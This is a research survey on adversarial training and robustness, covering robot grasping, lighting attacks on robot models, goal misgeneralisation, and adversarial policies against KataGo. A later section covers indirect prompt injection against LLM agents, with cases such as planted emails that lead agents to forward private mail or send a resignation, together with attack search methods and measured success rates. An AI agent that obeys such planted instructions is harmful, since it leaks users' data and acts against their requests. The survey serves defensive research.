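Traffic scenes consist of paths that a program can alter directly, but no short list of numbers describes every mug a robot might have to pick up. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, first train a pair of networks that compress an object's shape into a short code z and rebuild the shape from it. Another network predicts the cost C̃(z), meaning how badly the current policy would do with that object. Their method, DRAGEN, then starts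 from the code z₀ of an existing object and changes it to raise the predicted cost:

$$z\leftarrow z_0+\eta\,\nabla_z\big[\tilde C(z)-\lambda\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2\big]$$

The second term keeps the new object similar to the old one. Rebuilding a shape from the new code might produce a mug with a smaller opening. DRAGEN adds the new objects to the training set, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle 30 times.

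Ren and Majumdar tested three policies from each training method on a real robot arm with 40 common objects. The policies trained with DRAGEN picked up 39, 39 and 38 of them. Those trained with domain randomisation, which here meant joining simple shapes at random, picked up 36 each, and those trained without added objects picked up 34, 34 and 33. DRAGEN's advantage over domain randomisation was eight grasps in 120, which is small but consistent across the policies.

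The random objects looked much less realistic than DRAGEN's, so realism may explain part of the difference. Adding them to training lowered success on the original training objects from 0.890 to 0.866, while adding DRAGEN's raised it to 0.911. The hardware test also used everyday objects, and nobody searched for objects that would make the trained policies fail.

Recent work has moved to vision-language-action models, and one study of lighting shows that a robustness score can be misleading. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attack a robot with a spotlight. They search over six settings, including the light's colour, intensity and height, for the values that push the arm furthest off course and make the task fail. Without special training, a small model called SmolVLA succeeded in 58% to 89% of attempts across three sets of simulated tasks in normal light.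 Its success rate fell to between 8% and 22% under random spotlights and to zero under the optimised ones.

Watanabe and colleagues then retrained the model on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. In the first set of tasks, the retrained model succeeded 79.4% of the time in normal light and 78.8% under the optimised spotlight. Training on random variation therefore almost eliminated the spotlight's effect on these tasks, without any adversarial search.

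The model had largely stopped using colour. Training shifted hues anywhere on the colour wheel, so a red object often appeared blue or green while the correct movement stayed the same. The retrained model still succeeded up to 90.5% of the time on grey images. On a real arm that had to choose between a red ball and a blue one, it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the model without this training. Picking a ball at random and never dropping it would succeed about half the time.

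Watanabe and colleagues' solution, ChromaGuard, keeps hue fixed and varies the other four properties. It succeeded in 95.0% of attempts at the ball task in normal light and 88.8% under attack. They describe it as adversarial training and write it as a min-max problem, but searching for the worst setting took too much computation, so they drew settings at random. The improvement over the first method therefore came from a better choice of what to vary. Changing a ball's hue can make "pick up the red ball" the wrong instruction for the picture.

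*PerturBot* (2026) gives some evidence that the effects of such training are specific to the kind of perturbation used. The robot model π0.5 succeeded 42% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding one of three kinds of perturbation to the training raised this to between 52% and 56%, and adding two raised it to 64%. These success rates are uncertain by 13 or 14 points either way, so the smaller differences could be chance. Separate scores for how well the model uses vision, language and action show a clearer pattern. Each kind of perturbation roughly doubled one score and barely changed the other two.

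Tests that cover only a few kinds of change can miss this. *RobustVLA* (2025), which retrains robot models by reinforcement learning, tests them on five image changes, such as shifts and occlusions, and on random noise added to their movements. None of these changes comes from a search for the models' weaknesses. The tests also leave out some of the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, such as a different starting position for the arm or extra objects in the scene.

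### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

The agents discussed so far failed mostly because they could no longer do their task. Wang and Liu observe that misplaced items usually disrupt an agent's skills without giving it a different aim. But an agent can also stay competent in a new environment and pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested whether regret-based training prevents it.

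In the main example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. In most training mazes, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does as well as one that has learned to find cheese. The two can be distinguished only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.001 below the best possible. Ordinary training that gets this close to the best average may therefore produce this mouse, which will fail in most mazes if the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment. An adversary rewarded for regret would instead keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the mouse's regret is close to 1.

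Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this reasoning into a guarantee. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy acts optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every permitted maze. Its average regret after deployment is also at most ε, however often the cheese is away from the corner. The bound must be modified when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

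The experiments compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to the levels it replays. The share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the wrong one ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Nearly all the test levels distinguish the two goals.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished the cheese from the corner. The regret-based methods all succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. In a second environment, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the agent could learn to look for the dish instead. Domain randomisation needed only about 1% there, so the share required evidently depends on the task.

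The third environment exposed a problem with estimating regret. The agent collected keys to open chests, and most training levels had three keys and ten chests. In the test levels, with ten keys and three chests, an agent with the wrong goal wasted time collecting keys it did not need. ACCEL used the highest return the agent had achieved as its estimate of the best possible return. With so few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by luck, so the estimate was too low and ACCEL overlooked such levels in training. As a result, it did worse than domain randomisation.

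When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave ACCEL the exact best return, it worked well in all three environments as long as some training levels distinguished the goals, even if only one in 100,000 did. When none did, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create such levels. These results are encouraging, but they could calculate the exact return only because the levels were simple enough for a program to solve.

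The method also relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels. If the designer's reward function is wrong there, regret-based training will concentrate on those levels and teach the agent the wrong behavior. The test levels came from a random generator, so even the successful agents might fail in a maze built to defeat them.

### Separating adversarial choice from variety

A clean test of adversarial selection would give two agents the same amount of training on the same range of environments, with one agent's environments drawn at random and the other's selected by a search. The mouse experiments come closest to this. Robust PLR draws its levels from the same distribution as domain randomisation, so its advantage in the cheese-in-the-corner task when 1% of levels were useful must come largely from the selection. When about 10% were useful, random levels were enough, so selection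 mattered mainly when useful levels were rare.

The Overcooked and driving experiments lack this comparison, although both could add it fairly easily. Wang and Liu would need an agent trained with ten random kitchens and none found by the attack. Zhang and colleagues would need a car trained against a path drawn at random from the 32 plausible ones. Their experiment does isolate the value of recomputing attacks during training.

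Ren and Majumdar ran a similar comparison on a different task, in which a policy had to swing up and balance a pendulum using images of a handwritten digit on the wall, taken by a camera attached to the pendulum. They trained policies on one collection of handwriting and tested them on another, using seven digits. A reward of 1 corresponds to a policy that is given the pendulum's exact position. The table shows test rewards averaged over the seven digits.

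| Added training pictures | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Random changes to the digit's code | 0.68 |
| DRAGEN | 0.73 |
| DRAGEN without the smoothness constraint | 0.66 |

The random changes were about as large as DRAGEN's but produced almost no gain, so most of DRAGEN's gain seems to come from the search. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the random version also left out cost prediction, which affects how the codes represent the digits, and produced lower-quality pictures.

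The last row of the table shows DRAGEN without its usual limit on how sharply the predicted cost can change between similar codes. The limit is there so that moving a long way in the code makes a real difference to the task. Without it, the search still looked for pictures with a high predicted cost, but training on them did no better than adding no pictures.

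## Does the protection hold against attacks that training did not cover?

An agent trained on adversarial environments can still meet two kinds of new attack. The first is a change that training could have produced but didn't, such as a new arrangement of onions in an Overcooked kitchen. A developer can test for these attacks by running a new search against the finished agent. The second is a type of change that training left out, such as a slippery floor when training only moved the onions. Testing for these attacks requires a search over that type of change.

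Many evaluations do neither, and score the defence on the attack that prompted it. Write w(α, π) for the share of episodes in which attacker α defeats policy π. The defender needs to know the worst case over the whole set A of possible attackers, and an old attack gives only a lower limit on that:

$$\max_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}} w(\alpha,\pi)\;\ge\;w(\alpha_{\text{old}},\pi)$$

Before the defence, the old attacker's win rate may be close to the highest that any attacker could achieve, because the old attacker trained against that agent. The defence lowers the old attacker's win rate in particular. Even if that rate falls to 0%, a new attacker might still win every time.

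Opponents in games are the clearest case to study because they change the environment only through legal moves, which don't alter the task or make it impossible.

### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) attacked agents in four two-player games between simulated robots. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In Sumo Humans, two-legged robots wrestle each other, and in Sumo Ants, four-legged robots do. Bansal and colleagues had trained the victim agents in earlier work by self-play (against random earlier versions of their opponents) for at least 680 million time steps.

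The attacker freezes the victim and trains only the opponent, which turns the two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

T is the rule that produces the next state from the current state s and both players' actions. The victim's action a_ν comes from its fixed policy π_ν, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker needs to see how the victim acts but does not need access to its network's weights. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning.

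The adversaries beat most of their victims without learning to play. In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, they lay on the ground in contorted positions and never touched the victim, which fell over or played badly anyway. Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view of its opponent in You Shall Not Pass, so that it always saw the opponent in a typical starting position. The masked runner did worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of its games against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. The adversary also produced very different activity in the victims' networks than normal opponents did. Self-play had apparently given the victims little practice in such situations, although the rules had always allowed them.

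Gleave and colleagues then fine-tuned the runner against the adversary for another 20 million steps, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A runner fine-tuned only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. A runner that faced each kind of opponent in half of its episodes kept most of that skill, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

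Repeating the attack on the fine-tuned runners produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the original adversary had before the defence. Testing against the original adversary alone would not have revealed this vulnerability.

Still, the new adversaries won differently, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Gleave takes this as a sign that the fine-tuned runners were meaningfully more robust, since confusing them no longer worked. That seems reasonable, though the evidence comes from one game and one round of defence. The added robustness would matter in a setting where an attacker cannot get close enough to trip anyone.

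### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The simulated robots may have been easy to beat because they were not especially good at their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

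KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then explores the consequences. Researchers measure search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues' attacker could run KataGo's network on any board position but could not see its weights. An ordinary Go program assumes, when searching ahead, that its opponent will play as it would. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves. A new adversary loses every game against a strong opponent and learns little from it, so they trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against later versions, and finally against KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

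The first adversary trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

Repeating the attack on the defended program exposed a far more serious weakness. The new "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the defended program played without search, and 95.7% of games when the program used 4,096 visits.

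The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo do not come from general skill at Go. People can also use its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help.

### Three defences and their replacements

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, again with a cyclic attack.

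In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up by testing later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of this training, and two defences of their own.

One defense was iterated adversarial training, which started from the undefended KataGo. In each of nine rounds, the program trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could beat the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

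The other was a new architecture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and the network might have trouble following a ring around the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points in a single layer.

The table gives the adversaries' win rates. The compute column compares each adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the victim's.

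| Defence | Original cyclic adversary | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 0% | 91% ("gift" attack) | 512 | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 0% | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 0% | 56% | 65,536 | 9% |
| Iterated training | a few per cent at most | 81% | 512 | 5% |
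| Iterated training | a few per cent at most | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
| Iterated training | a few per cent at most | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

For comparison, the original adversary won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training this adversary took 10% as much compute as training KataGo, rather than 14%, because they use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

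Every defence nearly eliminated the old attack, but new attacks still defeated all of them. The transformer result is weaker evidence than the others, because the transformer had relatively little training and its attacker used more compute in total. Most of the attacker's compute went into the original cyclic adversary, though. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with 563 for training the transformer.

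Almost all the new adversaries relied on capturing a ring of stones. They differed in the ring's size and the stones inside it, and Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur could defend against any of them by capturing the inner stones first. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as though it could take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives.

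Iterated training also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, it lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests why examples of rings don't teach the network a general rule. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that players have a rule of thumb for telling whether a small enclosed space (an "eye") really protects a group. The rule depends on who holds the corners around the space, and it can fail when the group loops back on itself. A person can usually grasp this after a few examples. The network seems to need examples of each combination of ring size, inner stones and neighbouring groups, and there are far too many to cover. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying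 problem is "still unsolved".

These results give some idea of how much a new training environment helps an agent. All of the attacks used legal moves, so self-play could have produced the same games, and many closely resembled positions that the developers had deliberately added to training. An agent can fail in situations that its training could produce if they rarely come up during training.

### How to test a defence with new attacks

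The Go studies also show that testing a network only against an old adversary can make it look safer than it is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and tested it in 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network. This is an improvement in reading such positions, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network. The pure transformer looked even safer against the old adversary until Tseng and colleagues retrained that adversary.

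Retraining the attacker once may not be enough to test a defense either. During iterated training, three of the nine adversaries did poorly against their target programs, which made those programs look robust. The final adversary beat all three programs, even when they used a lot of search, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

It therefore helps to search from several starting points. Tseng and colleagues trained some adversaries from the finished cyclic adversary and others from an early version of it that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. Training from the early version produced the gift attack and also the successful attack on the program with iterated training that took the least compute.

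Since some attack will nearly always exist in a game as complex as Go, Tseng and colleagues also define robustness by the resources an attack requires. A program's training-compute robustness is the minimum compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more search per move than the program. A successful attack sets an upper limit on this figure, but a failed attack can't set a lower limit because a better training method might have succeeded.

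A program fails their second measure if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, could consistently have avoided the loss. All of the defended programs fail. This measure may be the more useful one for a delivery robot, whose owner will mainly want to know whether it makes mistakes that a person wouldn't.

### Cost, search and variety

A defence can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack. According to *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of the Go work, new attacks took more compute against the defended programs than against the original KataGo. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could take too much compute to be practical.

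Iterated adversarial training made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched deeply, but apparently not when it searched little. A new adversary trained against the defended program won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary never won more than 4% of games.

Attackers can also build on each other's work. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo started from an earlier adversary that had taken 3,378 GPU-days to train. Updating it took another 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7% of what KataGo's own training took. Once somebody has published a successful attack, people can copy it in their own games without using any compute.

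More search helps against some attacks more than others. Increasing it from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version from 65% to 27%. A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggests that some of the newer attacks work by delaying the disaster beyond the point to which the program looks ahead, which would explain why extra search defeats them. Search was much less effective against the cyclic attack on the undefended KataGo, which still won 72% of games at ten million visits. Searching that deeply takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and a robot that makes ten decisions a second cannot search nearly as deeply.

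More varied adversaries might help as well. In iterated training, the attackers took 18 times as much compute as the defender, so a faster way of finding attacks would allow many more rounds. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that train against a population of opponents. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence from another two-player setting. It tested each finished policy by freezing it and training a new opponent to exploit it. Almost all the policies from two-player methods, including the population methods League and PSRO, were harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. That is a weak baseline, though, and League and PSRO were still exploitable to some degree. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that population methods take more computation and that the benefit of adding members shrinks as the population grows.

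Soon after the original attack, the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might have a bug or two that adversarial training could fix, or there might always be another exploit, however many the developers fixed. After nine rounds of training and well over a year of added positions, the first possibility looks unlikely. The second isn't established either, since the attacks did get weaker at high search and nearly all of them exploited the same misunderstanding.

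The Go results may also not apply to other systems, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should instead be easy to defend, because the programs are far better than any human, the attacker has few legal moves each turn, and nothing in the game forces a choice between playing well and playing safely. The simulated robots showed the same pattern in a very different setting, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Go.

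The driving results are more encouraging. Under fresh attacks, the car trained with CAT still crashed less often than one without adversarial training, so it kept some protection. CAT's attacker could only choose a plausible path for one vehicle, while a Go adversary can make any legal move for hundreds of turns. Protection may last longer when the attacker has less freedom, although CAT's test attacks also came from the same generator as its training attacks.

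### Changes the generator cannot produce

Even a perfect search during training would guarantee nothing about attacks outside the training set, because minimax regret limits the agent's regret only in environments that the generator can build. For example, two delivery robots might be trained on every possible arrangement of walls, but always in empty corridors, and act identically in all of them. When another robot comes towards them, one might stop while the other drives on. Both meet the guarantee equally well, and more training in empty corridors could not favour either one. Which robot the developer gets depends on how the network happens to generalise.

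The protection may generalise well to new attacks, but the benefit can also be close to zero. Cars trained with Robust PLR coped with Formula One circuits that its generator could not produce, and image classifiers trained on pixel noise gained some resistance to snow and elastic warping. However, a classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against recolouring gained almost no protection against other attacks.

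For agents, a clean experiment would leave a whole type of change out of training. For example, researchers could train a robot on adversarial layouts and lighting without varying the friction, then search for the friction at which it does worst. The Overcooked, driving and grasping studies all tested on the same broad type of change they had trained on. *PerturBot* came closer to this experiment and found that the gains were mostly specific to the kind of perturbation used in training, but it did not search for the worst case.

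In Go, the gift attack is a useful approximation of an attack that training did not cover. The positions that KataGo's developers had added to its training by December 2023 all involved rings. The gift attack did not involve rings, and it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. When the developers later added positions from the gift attack too, Tseng and colleagues went back to a cyclic attack, which uses rings, and won again.

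Attacks can also differ from those in training in the number of attackers. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies multi-agent settings in which the attackers are third parties rather than the victim's direct opponents. In one task, victims retrained against the attack scored 0.82 without it and 0.44 under it, even with the number of attackers given in advance. The paper also considers PATROL, a defence based on game theory, and retrains the attackers after changing their number. It argues that PATROL is poorly suited to such attacks because its theory assumes two agents with directly opposed interests.

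Developers can enlarge the set of situations used in training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which chooses the environment and the opponent together, so that an agent faces each opponent in the places where it causes the most trouble. This would cover the robot coming down the corridor if the developers had included other robots. A larger set is also harder to search. Even in Go, which has one board and a few rules, nine rounds of attack and defence left some ways of capturing a ring undiscovered.

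## Do the same limits appear in language-model agents?

A language-model agent carries out tasks by reading text and calling tools, such as programs that fetch email or click buttons on a web page. Strangers write much of the text it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or an on-screen element, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. This is an environment-level attack, like the misleading sheet of paper in the delivery robot's corridor, because the attacker changes only what the agent comes across while working, not the model or the user's request.

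*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's experience with its Gemini models. In one example, a user regularly asks Gemini to summarise unread email, and an attacker who knows this sends a message containing instructions. Gemini retrieves the message with the others, follows the instructions and forwards the user's private messages to the attacker. In a jailbreak, by contrast, users themselves try to make the model break its developer's rules. A model that refuses every harmful request can still follow injected instructions, because forwarding an email is an ordinary action.

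### Why no distance measure fits

An attacker who alters an image's pixels stays within a norm bound because a larger change might alter what the image shows. A hostile email has no original version to stay close to. The attacker writes all of it, at any length, so counting altered words or tokens (the word fragments that models process) cannot show whether the email is an attack. A real supplier and a fraudster could send identically worded messages asking the reader to send payments to a new address.

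The right response also depends on what the user wants. Instructions in a landlord's email carry the user's authority if the user says "do what my landlord's email asks", but not if the user only asks for a summary of the email.

An agent could resist every injection by ignoring whatever it retrieves, much as the randomly acting policy in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example was immune to false observations. But then it could not summarise an email or compare prices. It has to use the content without following instructions embedded in it. Shi and colleagues argue that agents are vulnerable to injection because current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions from data.

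### Searching for hostile text

Shi and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$x_{adv}^{*}=\arg\max_{x_{adv}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{A}\big(M(x_{user},\,d_{priv},\,x_{adv}),\;d_{priv}\big)\Big]$$

M is the model, x_user the user's request, d_priv the private information in the conversation and x_adv the planted text. The function A equals 1 if the model makes a working tool call that sends the private information to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows neither the secret nor the exact request beforehand, so the average of A runs over both, and in practice the attacker develops the text using invented ones. Pixel attacks usually compute new noise for each picture, but here a single text has to work on many people, and the attacker can then send it to all of them.

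The attacks used three search methods. TAP and Actor Critic write natural language, while Beam Search assembles strings of random-looking tokens. At least one of the three succeeded in more than 70% of test cases in every setting against Gemini 2.0 without defences. A highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to produce.

### Training an agent to keep to the user's task

To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues created a large set of synthetic conversations in which the model uses tools and handles private information. They ran their attacks on these conversations to generate thousands of successful injections. To get an example of good behaviour for each injection, they added a warning to the model's prompt and kept the responses in which it carried out the original request. They filtered out any response that still obeyed the attacker, then fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples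 and added reinforcement learning.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) trains a model on pairs of answers. The procedure takes a user's instruction and its accompanying data, then inserts a second instruction, picked from elsewhere in the dataset, at a random position in the data. A frozen copy of the model answers each instruction separately. Its answer to the user's instruction is the preferred one, y_w, and its answer to the inserted instruction is the rejected one, y_l. Training uses direct preference optimisation, whose standard loss is

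$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the full input, π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to answer the user and less likely to answer the attacker. Because both answers come from the model itself, training changes little else about how it writes. But the inserted instructions are ordinary ones in ready-made attack formats, and the procedure does not search for the text most likely to make the current model obey the attacker.

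OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that work on the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it several times based on the agent's reasoning and actions before settling on a final version. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning. In one attack it found, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then retrained the agent on attacks of this kind.

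OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) goes further by training an attacker and a group of defender models at the same time through self-play. The attacker is rewarded for each valid failure it causes, and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so refusing everything is a poor strategy for them. OpenAI then used the trained attacker, GPT-Red, to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The self-play stage is the closest counterpart in language models to the min-max training of image classifiers, or to the alternating rounds of attack and defence in Go.

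Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its Claude models on simulated web pages that contain prompt injections, and rewards them for recognising the planted instructions and refusing to follow them. It also keeps collecting successful attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and real use, and trains later models against them.

### What the developers measured

The fullest before-and-after figures are for Gemini, and Google DeepMind measured them itself. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an attack designed for each model extracted a passport number, and the number of queries used to build the attack on Gemini 2.5. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

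| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Queries, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 2,160 |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 1,560 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 12,519 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 94.6 | 2,160 |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 | 12,480 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 | did not succeed |

Averaged over the six rows, attack success fell from 89% to 42%. It fell most for random-looking strings and least for fluent text aimed at the tool left out of training. Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the added capability made it easier to attack in natural language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

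Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks. In a set of 1,799 prompts, injections designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts involved tools absent from Gemini 2.5's training. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only these attacks.

They also found that redesigning an attack for a particular defence does not always make it stronger. Across eight other defences and three attacks, the redesigned version did at least as well as the old one in 16 of 24 cases and worse in the other eight. In those eight cases, the defended model probably gave the search a poor signal, as the thresholds in Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier did. A careful test therefore needs both old and redesigned attacks.

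Claude Opus 4.5 appeared much less robust when Anthropic switched to a stronger test. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 8.0% of the time without extra safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards that scanned web content for injections. Later models reduced the success rate on this test to zero, so Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Opus 4.5 failed against these attacks 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025.

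The safeguards stopped about 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the older test, but only about 5% in the newer one. The model used extended reasoning only in the newer test, so that test's harder attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern resembles what happened with KataGo's defences.

Opus 5, a 2026 model, failed 3.8% of the time on the stronger test, and no attack succeeded once Anthropic added its newer content scanners and a classifier that checks the agent's actions. With the same protection, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against a sister model, Fable 5. These are large improvements, but they come from Anthropic's own test, and the company retired its previous test because of a score of zero.

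OpenAI's best-known figure is the 0.05% failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it highlights, on GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the hostile text comes from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), citing OpenAI's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing), reports that attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time when the text was hidden in emails, web pages or tool outputs. Two sister models had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%.

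The 0.05% figure also comes from tests against GPT-Red, the attacker that had supplied GPT-5.6's training data. GPT-Red revises its attacks based on the target's responses, so this is a harder test than replaying old attacks. OpenAI does not describe training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, the step that exposed the Go programs' weaknesses.

Some of OpenAI's other tests are easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a routine evaluation against known injection attacks, and a good score on it is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. OpenAI published no success rates for the 2025 Atlas update and declined to say whether successful attacks had measurably fallen, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

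### How much the number of attempts matters

An attacker can send ten emails as easily as one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, those rates would be 38% and 99%. The lower measured rates suggest that attempts are not independent, perhaps because the model resists reliably in some situations and is weak in others.

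Attack success also depends on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% after 200 attempts with safeguards. Attacks can also succeed in coding environments. Citing the system card for the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on coding, or 2.09% with safeguards.

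On Gray Swan's general injection test, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own browser software, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar ones (at 95% confidence). That bound doesn't apply to new kinds of attack.

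### Adaptive tests of published defences

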